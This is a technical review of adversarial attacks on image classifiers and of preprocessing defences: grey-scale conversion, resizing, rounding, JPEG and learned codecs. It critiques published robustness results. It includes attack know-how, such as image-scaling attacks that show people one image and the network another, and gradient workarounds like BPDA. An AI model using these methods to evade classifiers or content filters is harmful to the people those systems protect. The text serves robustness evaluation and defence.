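Two formulas are common for turning a pixel's red, green and blue values into one grey value:

$$\text{plain average}=\tfrac13(R+G+B),\qquad \text{luminance}=0.299R+0.587G+0.114B .$$

The luminance weights reflect the eye's greater sensitivity to green. Both sets of weights add up to 1. As in the earlier example of a scanned invoice, equal changes of ε to all three values therefore survive in full, while changes in different directions partly cancel:

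| Directions of the three changes | Change in plain average | Change in luminance |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | ε | ε |
| Red differs | 0.33ε | 0.40ε |
| Green differs | 0.33ε | 0.17ε |
| Blue differs | 0.33ε | 0.77ε |
| Average, if directions are independent | 0.50ε | 0.59ε |

If the directions are independent, the four cases are equally likely, which gives the last row. Attacks on colour networks keep more of the change than that, because they tend to push the three values the same way. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *Perception Matters*, measured this for a one-step attack on detectors of computer-generated faces. Across 10,000 pixels, the correlations between the directions were about 0.42 to 0.49. At these correlations, all three directions agree in about 59% of pixels instead of 25%, and the mean change after plain averaging is about 0.73ε.

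Attacks on ImageNet classifiers also change brightness more than colour. *Adversarial Perturbations Prevail in the Y-Channel of the YCbCr Color Space* (Pestana, Akhtar and colleagues, 2020) reports the sizes of the brightness component and two colour components of perturbations on 5,000 images. For a one-step attack on a ResNet-50, the brightness component was about 1.5 to 1.7 times as large as either colour component. The conversion formula explains little of this difference, since independent changes to the red, green and blue channels would give a ratio below 1.1. Pestana and colleagues also found that attacks confined to brightness fooled networks more often than unrestricted attacks of the same size.

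An attacker who includes the conversion in the gradient computation loses even less. By the chain rule, the gradient for each colour value is the gradient for the grey value times that colour's weight. The weights are positive, so all three gradients have the same sign, and an L∞ attack moves all three values by the full ε. Except where the pixel range limits it, the attack can produce every grey image within ε of the original. The attacker loses only the two colour directions that leave brightness unchanged.

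Under an L2 limit, an attacker changes the grey value most by changing each colour channel in proportion to its weight in the grey-scale conversion. Software often copies the grey value into three identical channels for a network that expects colour. With luminance weights, conversion and copying can together increase the L2 length of a perturbation by up to 16%.

Grey-scale conversion is linear, so it does not mask gradients. If the software also rounds the grey value to a whole number, the rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so the attack should skip the rounding step when calculating gradients.

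*Functional Adversarial Attacks* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) compared grey and colour versions of a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10. The grey versions converted every image to grey-scale in both training and testing. The attacks included the usual L∞ attack at 8/255, one that replaced each colour with a similar one throughout the image, and one that shifted pixels slightly.

| Network | Clean accuracy | L∞ attack | Recolouring | Shifted pixels |
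|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, normal training | 92.2% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 0.9% |
| Grey, normal training | 88.3% | 0.0% | 4.1% | 0.9% |
| Colour, trained on recoloured images | 88.7% | 5.7% | 45.8% | 3.6% |
| Grey, trained on recoloured images | 85.8% | 4.2% | 38.9% | 2.5% |

The two zeros are a floor effect, so they can't show whether grey-scale conversion helps at a smaller ε. The networks trained on recoloured images are more informative, and their grey version did worse under all three attacks. It did worse even under recolouring, because that attack can also change brightness. *Foundation Model-oriented Robustness* (2023) reports a similar result for a system that generates altered test images. The system had mostly shifted colours, but against a grey-scale ResNet it appeared to alter shapes instead, and the network was no more robust.

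The conversion can also reduce accuracy without any attack. In *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift* (2021), switching to grey test images lowered accuracy from 93.7% to 86.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 92.6% to 79.5% on a set of photographs from a 2017 competition. Both losses exceed Laidlaw and Feizi's 3.9 points, probably because these networks had been trained on colour images. The conversion doesn't reduce accuracy on pages that a scanner has already saved in grey.

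### Resizing and cropping as linear maps

When software shrinks an image, it calculates each new pixel as a weighted sum of old ones. The weights depend on the pixels' positions and not on their values, so resizing is a linear map. Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, write it for one colour as

$$D = L\,S\,R,$$

where S is the original image, D is the small one, L holds the vertical weights and R the horizontal ones.

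In one example, a row of nine pixels, s₁ to s₉, is shrunk to two. The first new pixel is 0.5s₃ + 0.5s₄ and the second is s₇. The other six pixels have no effect on the result.

The share of original pixels that affect the resized image depends on the scaling ratio β, which is the old width divided by the new one, and the kernel width σ, which is the number of neighbouring pixels the algorithm combines in each direction. If both are the same horizontally and vertically, this share is at most σ²/β². Shrinking from 1,024 to 224 pixels gives β ≈ 4.57. Quiring and colleagues read the kernel widths from the code of three widely used libraries, and the last column gives the results of their formula for this case.

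| Algorithm | σ in OpenCV and TensorFlow | σ in Pillow | Largest share used, OpenCV and TensorFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest pixel | 1 | 1 | 5% |
| Bilinear | 2 | 2β | 19% |
| Bicubic | 4 | 4β | 77% |
| Area average | β | β | 100% |

In the 2019 versions of the libraries, bilinear resizing, the default in several frameworks, used at most a fifth of the pixels in two of the libraries and all of them in Pillow. An attack that includes resizing should therefore call the same library, in the same version, as the deployed classifier.

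Resizing does little to stop an L∞ attacker. The weights for each new pixel add up to 1, so an attacker who moves all the contributing pixels by ε in the same direction moves the new pixel by ε. Wide, overlapping kernels do blur very fine patterns, but bicubic resizing can enlarge a perturbation because some of its weights are negative. Halfway between two pixels, a common version uses the weights −1/16, 9/16, 9/16 and −1/16. An attacker who moves the outer two pixels in the opposite direction to the inner two shifts the result by 1.25ε along a row, or about 1.56ε in two dimensions.

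Under L2, the choice of algorithm matters more. To shift one new pixel by d, the attacker needs a perturbation of length d divided by the L2 length of that pixel's weights. This is d for nearest-pixel resizing and βd, or about 4.6d, for an area average. For a whole image, *Preprocessors Matter!* gives the smallest perturbation that turns the resized image Mx into a chosen small image z:

$$\delta = M^{+}(z-Mx),$$

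where M is the full table of resizing weights and M⁺ is its pseudo-inverse, a standard substitute for the inverse when many large images shrink to the same small one. With the HopSkipJump attack, bicubic resizing needed an average perturbation of 4.5, between 3.7 for nearest-pixel and 6.0 for bilinear.

Cropping gives the discarded pixels a weight of zero. A crop from 256×256 to 224×224 pixels removes 23% of them, so a perturbation spread evenly over the whole image needs an L2 norm about 14% larger than one confined to the crop to have the same effect. The measured difference was 8% to 16%. A white-box attack that computes gradients through the crop doesn't perturb the discarded pixels, because their gradient is zero.

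### Attacks on the scaling step

If only a few pixels survive resizing, an attacker can hide a second image in them. *Seeing is Not Believing* (2019) introduced such image-scaling attacks and used them against cloud image services from Microsoft, Baidu and others. The attacker chooses a source image S for people to see and a small target image T for the network, then solves

$$\min_{\Delta}\ \|\Delta\|_2^2\quad\text{with}\quad \|\mathrm{scale}(S+\Delta)-T\|_\infty\le\tau ,$$

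where τ is a small tolerance and all pixels must stay in the valid range. Suppose a classifier shrinks scans from 1,024 to 224 pixels by keeping the nearest ones. The attacker can overwrite that 5% of an invoice with the pixels of a letter. A person still sees an invoice, perhaps with faint specks, while the network receives a perfect letter. The attacker has to know the algorithm and the target size but needs no knowledge of the network. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) points out that the attack would work even on a network that resisted adversarial examples. It can also work the other way round, as *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) notes, so that people see forbidden content and the classifier sees something harmless.

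Quiring and colleagues tested the attack with 600 pairs of ImageNet photographs. The network recognised the hidden target image in 87% of cases with Pillow's bilinear resizing and in every case with the other standard algorithms. Hiding the target from people was harder. Most of the 36 participants did not notice it with OpenCV or TensorFlow at scaling ratios above 5, but they always noticed it with Pillow's bilinear and bicubic resizing. Area averaging was the most resistant to attack. Two attacks designed for it still delivered the target image to the network every time, but the target was also visible in every full-size image.

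The usual perturbation budgets don't suit scaling attacks. The attacker may have to turn a pixel that survives resizing from white to black, which far exceeds an L∞ limit of 8/255. Under an L0 limit of 5% of pixels, however, the attacker in the invoice example could replace everything the network sees. An L∞ score therefore doesn't show that a classifier resists these attacks, and a test that attacks the image after resizing can't detect them.

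Quiring and colleagues also proposed a filter to repair the weaker algorithms. It replaces each pixel that resizing would use with the median of its neighbours. On attacked images, it restored the original prediction at least 99.6% of the time. Attackers who knew about the filter could get past it only by leaving visible traces, but they were still trying to hide a whole second image. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* exploited the weaknesses of scaling and of the network together, and found most scaling defences ineffective. A joint attack is easier because it needs only a small image that the network misclassifies.

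### Rounding to 8 bits

Attacks usually produce fractional pixel values, but common PNG and JPEG files store whole levels from 0 to 255. Rounding when an attacked image is saved can therefore erase part of the perturbation or push it over the limit ε. For example, if the original pixel is 200 and ε is 0.03 on the 0 to 1 scale, or 7.65 levels, an attacked value of 207.65 rounds to 208, which is 8 levels from the original and exceeds the limit.

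| Change found by the attack | Value in memory | Value in the file | Change in the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.4 | 200.4 | 200 | 0 |
| −2.6 | 197.4 | 197 | −3 |
| +7.65 | 207.65 | 208 | +8, over the limit |
| −7.65 | 192.35 | 192 | −8, over the limit |

The first row matters most for attacks that spread a small budget over many pixels. If an attack spread the usual L1 budget for ImageNet evenly, each value would change by only 0.07 levels, and rounding would remove the whole perturbation.

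The last two rows can't occur if ε and the original pixel values are whole numbers of levels, because rounding then never crosses the limit. Petrov and Hospedales's limits were all whole numbers, so they could safely round after clipping. Even with a whole-number ε, rounding can push the saved image over the limit if the original has fractional pixel values. If an earlier resizing step produced a pixel of 200.3 and the attack lowers it by 8 levels to 192.3, the file stores 192, a change of 8.3.

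Code that drops the fraction instead of rounding makes the saved image darker than the one the attack produced, because a change of +0.9 to a pixel value disappears while a change of −0.1 becomes −1.

Petrov and Hospedales warn that rounding an adversarial image may make the classifier's label correct again, and that very small perturbations may therefore have little practical meaning. Rounding is most likely to undo attacks that stop just past the decision boundary. An attack can avoid this by rounding each candidate before testing it and keeping only those that still cause an error.

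If the threat model has the attacker submitting an ordinary image file, the evaluator should do the following:

1. Clip the attacked image to ε and to the valid pixel range.
2. Round it to whole levels, ideally by saving it in a lossless format and loading it again.
3. Check ε once more on the rounded image.
4. Run the rounded image through g and f, and score the label.

An attacker who can pass numbers directly to the network does not have to round them. Evaluators can report scores for both the saved image files and the unrounded images, so that readers can compare the results with published scores for unrounded images.

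### Bit-depth reduction

Some defences round much more coarsely. With b bits per value on the 0 to 1 scale, the step is

$$g(x)=\frac{\mathrm{round}\big((2^b-1)\,x\big)}{2^b-1}.$$

Guo and colleagues used 3 bits, which leaves eight possible values about 36 levels apart. Using 4 bits gives 16 values, 17 levels apart. This rounding is part of the classifier, unlike the rounding from saving the file, so the pipeline checks the perturbation against ε before rounding.

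Coarse rounding erases some changes and enlarges others. With 4 bits, pixel values of 200 and 196 both become 204, but 195 becomes 187. An attacker who lowers a pixel from 200 to 195 therefore changes the network's input by 17 levels instead of five.

On average, the two effects can cancel exactly. Away from the ends of the range, 17 whole levels round to each permitted value. With ε = 8, an attacker who wants to brighten the image can push eight of them up to the next permitted value, raising the network's input by 17 levels each time, but can't change the rounded value of the other nine. If pixel values are evenly spread, the average increase is 8 × 17/17 = 8 levels, the same as without rounding. Under L2, the attacker can do better by changing only pixels close to a rounding threshold. This may be why HopSkipJump needed a smaller perturbation when it accounted for 4-bit rounding than it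 did against the bare network.

Pages that contain only pure black and pure white are an exception. Both are permitted values, and with 4 bits a pixel has to move nine levels before it rounds to a different one. At ε = 8, rounding would undo every change to such a page, so no attack within the limit could succeed. Real scans also have grey pixels along the edges of letters, and the attacker can still make those round to a different value.

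Zero gradients stop a standard gradient attack on the complete classifier from making progress, as they do with rounded grey values. The usual remedy is to apply the rounding when computing the label and loss, but treat it as leaving the image unchanged when computing the gradient.

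## JPEG and other lossy compression

Lossy compression shrinks an image file by discarding detail that people are unlikely to notice. Adversarial perturbations are also hard to see, so compression may remove them too, and it often does when the attacker hasn't accounted for it. Attacks that do account for compression defeat most of this protection, although some recent codecs (programs that compress and restore images) retain part of it.

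### How JPEG changes a perturbation

A JPEG encoder works through five steps:

1. It converts each pixel's red, green and blue values into a brightness value Y, using the luminance formula for grey-scale conversion, and two colour values, Cb = 128 + 0.564(B − Y) and Cr = 128 + 0.713(R − Y).
2. It usually reduces the colour resolution by averaging Cb and Cr over each 2×2 group of pixels. Brightness keeps its full resolution.
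3. It cuts Y, Cb and Cr into blocks of 8×8 values, subtracts 128, and applies a cosine transform. This rewrites each block as a weighted sum of 64 wave patterns, from a flat block to a fine checkerboard.
4. It divides each of the 64 weights, or coefficients, by the matching entry in a table. Finer patterns mostly have larger entries, and a lower quality setting makes all the entries larger.
5. It rounds the results to whole numbers, then packs them into a file without further loss.

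The decoder multiplies the whole numbers by the table entries and reverses the other steps. If p(i, j) is the brightness in column i and row j of a block, after subtracting 128, the coefficient for the pattern with horizontal frequency u and vertical frequency v is

$$F(u,v)=\tfrac14\,C(u)\,C(v)\sum_{i=0}^{7}\sum_{j=0}^{7}p(i,j)\cos\frac{(2i+1)u\pi}{16}\cos\frac{(2j+1)v\pi}{16},$$

where C(0) = 1/√2 and C is 1 otherwise.

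Suppose a block is plain, so its coefficient for u = 4, v = 0 is zero. An attacker brightens the first, fourth, fifth and eighth columns by a levels and darkens the other four by the same amount. This matches the u = 4, v = 0 pattern exactly, so only that coefficient changes. Each of the 64 pixels adds a/8 to it, bringing it to 8a. The usual brightness table has an entry of 24 for this pattern, which common software halves to 12 at quality 75 and doubles to 48 at quality 25.

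| Change to each pixel | Coefficient | Quality 75: divided, rounded | Pattern after decoding | Quality 25: divided, rounded | Pattern after decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 level | 8 | 0.67 → 1 | 1.5 levels | 0.17 → 0 | erased |
| 2 levels | 16 | 1.33 → 1 | 1.5 levels | 0.33 → 0 | erased |
| 4 levels | 32 | 2.67 → 3 | 4.5 levels | 0.67 → 1 | 6 levels |
| 8 levels | 64 | 5.33 → 5 | 7.5 levels | 1.33 → 1 | 6 levels |

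When the original coefficient is 0, JPEG at quality 25 erases a perturbation of two levels but enlarges one of four levels to six. The effect also depends on the original coefficient. A coefficient of 20 rounds to 0, because 20/48 is 0.42. A change of one level raises it to 28, and 28/48 rounds to 1, so a one-level perturbation changes the network's input by six levels. An attacker who knows the quantization table can look for coefficients close to a rounding threshold. This may be why HopSkipJump, in the query attacks described earlier, needed a smaller perturbation when it accounted for JPEG than it did without compression.

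Fine patterns are less likely to survive compression. With ε = 8 levels, an attacker can move the coefficient of the finest pattern by at most about 53. Its table entry at quality 25 is 198, so a coefficient that starts at zero is rounded back to zero. Brightening the whole block by 8 levels moves the flat pattern's coefficient by 64, exactly twice its table entry of 32, so the change survives rounding. Averaging and a coarser table both weaken colour changes, but an attacker can avoid those losses by changing red, green and blue equally, which alters only Y.

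### Perturbations made without regard to compression

To measure how many adversarial examples remain effective after compression, evaluators can use a survival rate. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, define it as the share of misclassified adversarial images that the network still misclassifies after compression. With g for the compression,

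$$S=\frac{\#\{i: f(x_i+\delta_i)\ne y_i \text{ and } f(g(x_i+\delta_i))\ne y_i\}}{\#\{i: f(x_i+\delta_i)\ne y_i\}} .$$

If 500 attacked images fool the network and 200 of them still do after compression, S is 40%. The network may get some of those 200 images wrong after compression even without an attack. If there are 50 of these, leaving them out of both counts gives 150/450, or 33%.

Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016) published one of the first tests of JPEG as a defence, *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*. They attacked OverFeat, an ImageNet network, with a single gradient step and compressed the attacked images at quality 75. In one example, a perturbation of one level changed the top label from "agama", a lizard, to "rock crab" (probability 0.93), and compression restored "agama" (probability 0.96). The network's clean accuracy was 58%. The last column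 below estimates the survival rate from the net changes in accuracy.

| ε | Accuracy after attack | After attack and JPEG | Estimated survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 23% | 48% | 29% |
| 5/255 | 11% | 26% | 68% |
| 10/255 | 9% | 17% | 84% |

These estimates are probably a little high, because Dziugaite and colleagues give no accuracy for compressed images without an attack, so errors caused by JPEG itself count as attacks that survived compression. But the trend is clear, and they concluded that JPEG alone was not a solution.

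They also checked whether any noise of the same size would help. For each attacked image, they took the changes JPEG had made to the pixel values, shuffled them to random positions, and added them back. Accuracy at ε = 1/255 fell to 7%, whereas JPEG compression had raised it to 48%, so the benefit depended on the structure of JPEG's changes. They suggested that because most training photographs are JPEG files, a perturbation moves an image away from the kind the network was trained on, and compression moves it back.

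A year later, Guo and colleagues tested five transformations, including JPEG at quality 75. They preferred two more elaborate methods, which they considered strong because the methods were random and attackers could not compute gradients through them. Later work treated a lack of usable gradients as a reason to distrust a result.

More recent tests show how much survival depends on the classifier. Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *RAID*, built a set of adversarial images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures. In their post-processing tests, they attacked six detectors at once with ten steps of PGD, then gave the images to a seventh, repeating this so that each detector was left out once. They measured performance with AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random AI-generated image above a random real one, where 0.5 is chance. Their success measure is the relative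 drop,

$$100\times\frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{clean}}-\text{AUROC}_{\text{attacked}}}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{clean}}},$$

which is not a share of images and so is not comparable with S. The table averages it over three detectors built on CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, and four convolutional ones.

| ε | CLIP, no compression | CLIP, JPEG quality 75 | Convolutional, no compression | Convolutional, JPEG quality 75 |
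|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 86% | 33% | 59% | 52% |
| 16/255 | 93% | 56% | 73% | 71% |
| 32/255 | 95% | 73% | 84% | 77% |

JPEG compression weakened the attack considerably on the CLIP detectors but had little effect on it for the others. Many of these detectors still did no better than chance after compression, because a 50% drop from a near-perfect clean AUROC reduces a detector to guessing. Saving the images as PNG files, which only rounds pixel values to whole levels, made almost no difference.

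Eddoubi and colleagues compared every result with the AUROC of clean, unprocessed images, so the drops include any loss caused by JPEG compression itself. This matters more for their resizing test, because shrinking images to 64×64 pixels and enlarging them again destroys most of the detail that detectors rely on. That test left drops of 3% to 61% at ε = 16/255. Flipping images horizontally at random, which removes no detail, changed the drop by at most 7.9 points.

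Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) found in *How stealthy is stealthy?* that black-box attacks did much worse. They tested 150 images per attack, each meant to make a network label a cat as a dog, and allowed a large L∞ perturbation of up to 0.1. They counted an image as surviving if JPEG lowered the network's confidence in "dog" by less than 0.05.

| Attack | Surviving | Confidence loss below 0.3 |
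|---|---|---|
| ECLIPSE, their own attack | 18.67% | 89.33% |
| Square Attack | 15.33% | 26.67% |
| SimBA | 2.00% | 4.00% |
| SimBA, changing wave patterns instead of pixels | 1.33% | 4.67% |

The paper's conclusion presents the 89% as the share of attacks that still succeed after compression, but neither column measures how many images kept the wrong label. An image could lose almost 0.3 of its confidence and no longer be labelled "dog". ECLIPSE stops as soon as the score for "dog" passes 0.5, so even a modest loss may undo the attack. The paper also does not state the JPEG quality.

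ECLIPSE blurs its estimated gradients, which makes the perturbation smoother. Without the blur, only 0.67% of its images survived compression. This fits with JPEG's quantization table, which has smaller entries for coarse patterns, and Panebianco and colleagues explain the effect of Square Attack's large patches similarly. Coarseness isn't enough, though. The last attack in the table also changes mainly coarse patterns, and it may have done poorly because its changes were too faint to survive rounding.

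Stopping early probably explains much of the difference from RAID, whose attack keeps raising the loss for all ten steps. An attacker who expects compression but doesn't know the settings can likewise continue past the decision boundary to leave a safety margin.

### Getting a gradient through rounding

An attacker who knows the settings would normally include JPEG in the gradient calculation, but rounding prevents this from working. If a divided coefficient is 0.33, small changes to the pixels might move it to 0.32 or 0.34, and all three round to 0. The rounding function therefore has a slope of zero everywhere except at the halfway points, where its output jumps and the slope is undefined. The chain rule multiplies the network's gradient by this slope, so every pixel gets a gradient of zero and a standard gradient attack makes no progress, as with coarse rounding of pixels.

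One remedy is to replace rounding with a function that has a useful slope. A common choice for a divided coefficient c is

$$\widetilde{\mathrm{round}}(c)=\mathrm{round}(c)+\big(c-\mathrm{round}(c)\big)^3 .$$

For c = 0.33, this gives 0.036 instead of 0, with a slope of 3 × 0.33², or about 0.33. The slope is zero at whole numbers and rises to 0.75 near the halfway points, so the attack concentrates on coefficients that a small change could push to a different whole number. The other steps of JPEG are differentiable, except for clipping at the ends of the pixel range and the final rounding of pixels. In 2017, Shin and Song used a differentiable version of JPEG to craft images that remained adversarial after compression, which showed that ordinary JPEG does not reliably stop an informed attacker.

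The other remedy keeps the real JPEG but replaces its gradient. Athalye and colleagues named this the backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Each step of the attack does the following:

1. Run the real compression on the current image, giving z = g(x + δ), and compute the loss from z.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to z.
3. Pass that gradient back through a differentiable function g′ that behaves roughly like g, and use the result to update the perturbation.

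The simplest choice is the identity, g′(x) = x, as for coarse rounding. The attack then uses the gradient at z as if it were the gradient at x + δ. This is easy to program, but it ignores which patterns JPEG keeps and which it erases. An attacker can also train a neural network to approximate g and pass the gradient through that network.

With either remedy, the evaluator should apply the real compression to the final image before classifying it. A poor approximation may then cause the attack to miss errors, but it can't produce false ones.

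### Learned codecs as a defence

Learned codecs replace JPEG's fixed formulas with neural networks that encode an image into a short code and reconstruct it. They can produce better-looking images from less data. *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* (Räber, Plesner and colleagues, ETH Zurich, 2025) proposed using them to protect classifiers, and compared JPEG at quality 25 with two learned codecs, ELIC and HiFiC. At the settings tested, the learned codecs used about 0.14 and 0.15 bits per pixel, compared with 0.78 for JPEG. The table gives accuracy on Imagenette, an easy ten-class subset of ImageNet, after an attack of ten gradient steps at ε = 4/255.

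| Codec | ResNet-50, attack ignores codec | ResNet-50, attack includes codec | ViT-B/16, attack ignores codec | ViT-B/16, attack includes codec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | – | 4% | – |
| JPEG | 99% | 28% | 90% | 11% |
| ELIC | 98% | 54% | 98% | 50% |
| HiFiC | 97% | 38% | 99% | 26% |

Räber and colleagues claim in their abstract that the learned codecs remain substantially effective even against attackers with full access, which somewhat overstates their results. At ε = 8/255, the informed attack left ResNet-50 with 28% accuracy when ELIC was the defence, 20% with HiFiC and 21% with JPEG, so HiFiC did no better than JPEG. They also reported that compressing an image several times in a row made the defence much stronger.

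The same four researchers then re-tested these claims in *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025), using the full 1,000-class ImageNet task and a wider choice of codecs and attacks. They wanted to separate a codec's distortion from its realism. Distortion is the distance between a reconstruction and its original. Realism is how closely the reconstructions, taken together, resemble natural images. If a realistic codec loses the texture of some leaves, it may generate a plausible new one, which increases realism but doesn't reproduce the original.

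Two of the codecs, MRIC and CRDR, have an adjustable realism setting, so the researchers could compare low and high realism within one design. They also compared the low-realism codec Hyperprior with the high-realism codec HiFiC. The table shows how three of the codecs performed against different attacks at ε = 4/255 when placed in front of a ResNet-50.

| Attack | JPEG | Hyperprior | CRDR, high realism |
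|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.30% | 78.73% | 61.72% |
| PGD that ignores the codec | 65.68% | 48.76% | 59.80% |
| PGD with gradients through the codec | 8.72% | 78.84% | 35.88% |
| BPDA, codec treated as the identity | 18.70% | 10.94% | 56.36% |
| BPDA, codec imitated by a trained network | 5.19% | 0.98% | 47.62% |
| Maximise the codec's reconstruction error | 68.67% | 78.82% | 55.67% |
| Gradients from another realism setting | – | – | 34.50% |

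No single attack was best against all three compression methods. Hyperprior appeared almost perfectly robust when the attacker used Hyperprior's own gradients, but it failed on nearly every image when the attacker used gradients from an imitation of it. The attack using an imitation was also the strongest against JPEG, leaving 5.19% accuracy, but it ran for 100 steps while ordinary PGD ran for only ten, so the comparison doesn't prove that the imitation gives better gradients.

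Taking the most effective adaptive attack for each codec gives these results across ε:

| Codec | No attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 70.30% | 5.19% | 0.24% | 0.01% |
| ELIC | 60.03% | 16.43% | 4.98% | 0.34% |
| Hyperprior (low realism) | 78.73% | 0.98% | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| HiFiC (high realism) | 61.53% | 11.83% | 6.65% | 1.80% |
| MRIC, low realism | 52.80% | 26.68% | 12.20% | 2.90% |
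| MRIC, high realism | 63.06% | 39.00% | 21.10% | 6.40% |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.02% | 16.30% | 8.60% | 2.96% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.72% | 34.50% | 21.18% | 7.98% |

In all three pairs, the more realistic codec kept more accuracy under attack. For MRIC and CRDR, part of this advantage existed without an attack, because unrealistic reconstructions by themselves lower the classifier's accuracy. This explains only some of the gap, since at 4/255 robust accuracy was 35% of unattacked accuracy for CRDR with low realism and 56% with high realism.

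Räber and colleagues then checked whether masked gradients could explain the results. They ran PGD through several codecs for up to 400 steps on 5,000 images, and raised ε to see whether accuracy would fall to nearly zero. If a gradient attack still fails even when it is allowed to make large changes, its gradients are probably useless. As a control, they attacked Hyperprior with random numbers in place of the codec's gradient. All figures below are for 400 steps.

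| Codec | No attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 71.02% | 1.44% | 0.26% | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.14% | 19.60% | 7.68% | 1.52% | 0.26% |
| CRDR, high realism | 62.02% | 36.92% | 19.22% | 6.46% | 1.30% |
| Hyperprior | 79.20% | 79.06% | 78.92% | 79.18% | 77.84% |
| Hyperprior, random gradient | 79.20% | 79.10% | 79.22% | 78.74% | 76.58% |

Hyperprior's gradients were no more useful to the attack than random numbers, but with CRDR's gradients it caused errors on almost every image at a budget of 16/255. The standard deviation of the loss around attacked images, a measure of how uneven the loss is, was 0.05 for the classifier alone, 0.33 with CRDR at low realism and 0.32 with CRDR at high realism. High realism therefore did not seem to mask gradients more than low realism.

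The evidence supports a narrower conclusion than the abstract's statement that masked gradients don't explain the robustness. With either version of CRDR, the loss was about six times as uneven as with the classifier alone. At a perturbation budget of 16/255, attacking through an imitation of high-realism CRDR reduced accuracy to 7.98%, while ten steps of PGD with the true gradients reduced it to 13.93%. According to the appendix, CRDR still masks gradients to some extent.

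Running more attack steps also lowers the measured accuracy. High-realism CRDR had an accuracy of 36.10% at 4/255 after ten steps, 23.30% after 50, 20.84% after 100 and 19.22% after 400. The 34.50% in the earlier table is therefore a loose upper bound. The paper's comparison of CRDR with two adversarially trained networks also used ten steps. CRDR scored 35.88%, and the two networks scored 33.20% and 28.04%. CRDR would probably lose that lead under longer attacks, since extra PGD steps usually make little difference to adversarially trained networks.

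Realism still helped in the longest runs, more than doubling CRDR's accuracy at 4/255. But all the attacks used PGD, and those aimed at the classifier all used cross-entropy loss. A different loss or a gradient-free search could lower accuracy again.

Repeated JPEG compression made gradients computed through every round useless to the attack, but it left the classifier vulnerable. Against 50 rounds, a PGD attack at 8/255 that computed gradients through all of them left accuracy at 67.92%, barely below the unattacked 69.92%. When the attack computed gradients through a single round but the defence still used 50, accuracy fell to 7.10%, close to the 5.50% for a defence with only one round.

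The CRDR codec also did not help classifiers that were already robust. Räber and colleagues placed it in front of 11 leading ImageNet models from RobustBench, and every model did worse. Robust accuracy at 4/255 fell by 3.9 to 6.0 points, and clean accuracy fell by 1.4 to 2.7 points. The codec may discard details that these models had learned to use.

### Attacks after compression

In the tests so far, the attacker changes the image and the defender then compresses it. In April 2026, Evans and colleagues reported that attacks do more damage when the order is reversed and the attacker changes the compressed image C(x). The attacker then doesn't need gradients through the compression, because it has already happened.

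Since ε is measured from the compressed image, the total change from the original can be much larger than ε. If JPEG changes a pixel by 10 levels and the attacker changes it by another 5 in the same direction, the pixel ends up 15 levels from its original value, but only 5 count toward ε. Measuring ε this way is fair for an attacker who can alter only the compressed file. But comparing the result with that of an ordinary attack at the same ε attributes damage from the compression to the attacker.

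The paper's main ImageNet results also appear to compare attacks of unequal strength. ResNet-50's accuracy was 9.67% under ordinary PGD and 0.98% when PGD was applied after JPEG. The paper's default settings are ε = 2/255 and five steps for the ordinary attack, but ε = 0.02 (about 5/255) and ten steps for the attack after JPEG. The larger perturbation and extra steps could easily account for the difference in accuracy. The typical pixel error, by the paper's own distortion measure, was about 2.4 times as large when JPEG came first.

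When Evans and colleagues varied ε for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, they used matching values, and the effect was much smaller:

| ε | One step | JPEG, then one step | PGD | JPEG, then PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 42.10% | 38.20% | 28.50% | 22.10% |
| 0.04 | 22.80% | 19.50% | 0.04% | 0.01% |
| 0.06 | 10.03% | 8.46% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 0.08 | 4.50% | 3.80% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

According to the paper, the gap between the two orders grows with ε, but in these figures it shrinks from 3.9 points to 0.7 for the one-step attack. The figures also conflict with the paper's main CIFAR-100 results, which list the same 10.03% under ε = 0.03 instead of 0.06. In those results, the effect is reversed for PGD, which left 0.01% without compression and 4.73% after JPEG.

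In tests on six adversarially trained CIFAR-100 models, with a single stated perturbation limit of 8/255, accuracy was 4.5 to 8.2 points lower when JPEG compression was applied before PGD than under PGD alone. But the paper doesn't report these models' accuracy on compressed images without an attack. If JPEG alone lowers their accuracy by several points, as it did for the ImageNet networks, compression itself may account for much of that gap.

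Evans and colleagues attribute the effect to a shrinking of the region around each image where the classifier gives the correct label. To measure this region, they altered each of 100 correctly classified images in a grid of small steps along two directions and counted how many altered versions kept the right label. The share fell as JPEG quality dropped from 95 to 10. However, they compressed each version after altering it, the order in which they had found compression helpful. To support their explanation, they would have to compress the image first and then alter it.

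The theoretical argument also has a gap. If the classifier's scores change by at most L per unit of perturbation, and the correct label leads by a margin m, an attacker needs a perturbation of at least about m/L. The paper presents this limit as the largest perturbation the classifier can withstand, but the reasoning shows only that it is a lower bound on that maximum.

Compression may leave some images closer to being misclassified. JPEG lowers the accuracy of most classifiers trained on ordinary photographs, so it must reduce the margin on at least some images. An evaluator could measure the effect by attacking each image x and its compressed version C(x) with the same ε, step size and number of steps, using only images that the classifier labels correctly before and after compression.

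## Telling a failed attack from a robust model

High robust accuracy may come from a weak attack instead of a robust classifier. With the Hyperprior codec, 78.84% of images were classified correctly under one attack and 0.98% under another, and no one could have predicted the second figure from the first. Evaluators therefore have to test the attack as well as the model.

### Checks with a known answer

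In 2019, Carlini and colleagues compiled a list of checks, each of which would have exposed a flaw in some published evaluation. Most of the checks follow from the idea that an attacker who can do everything another attacker can, and more, should never do worse.

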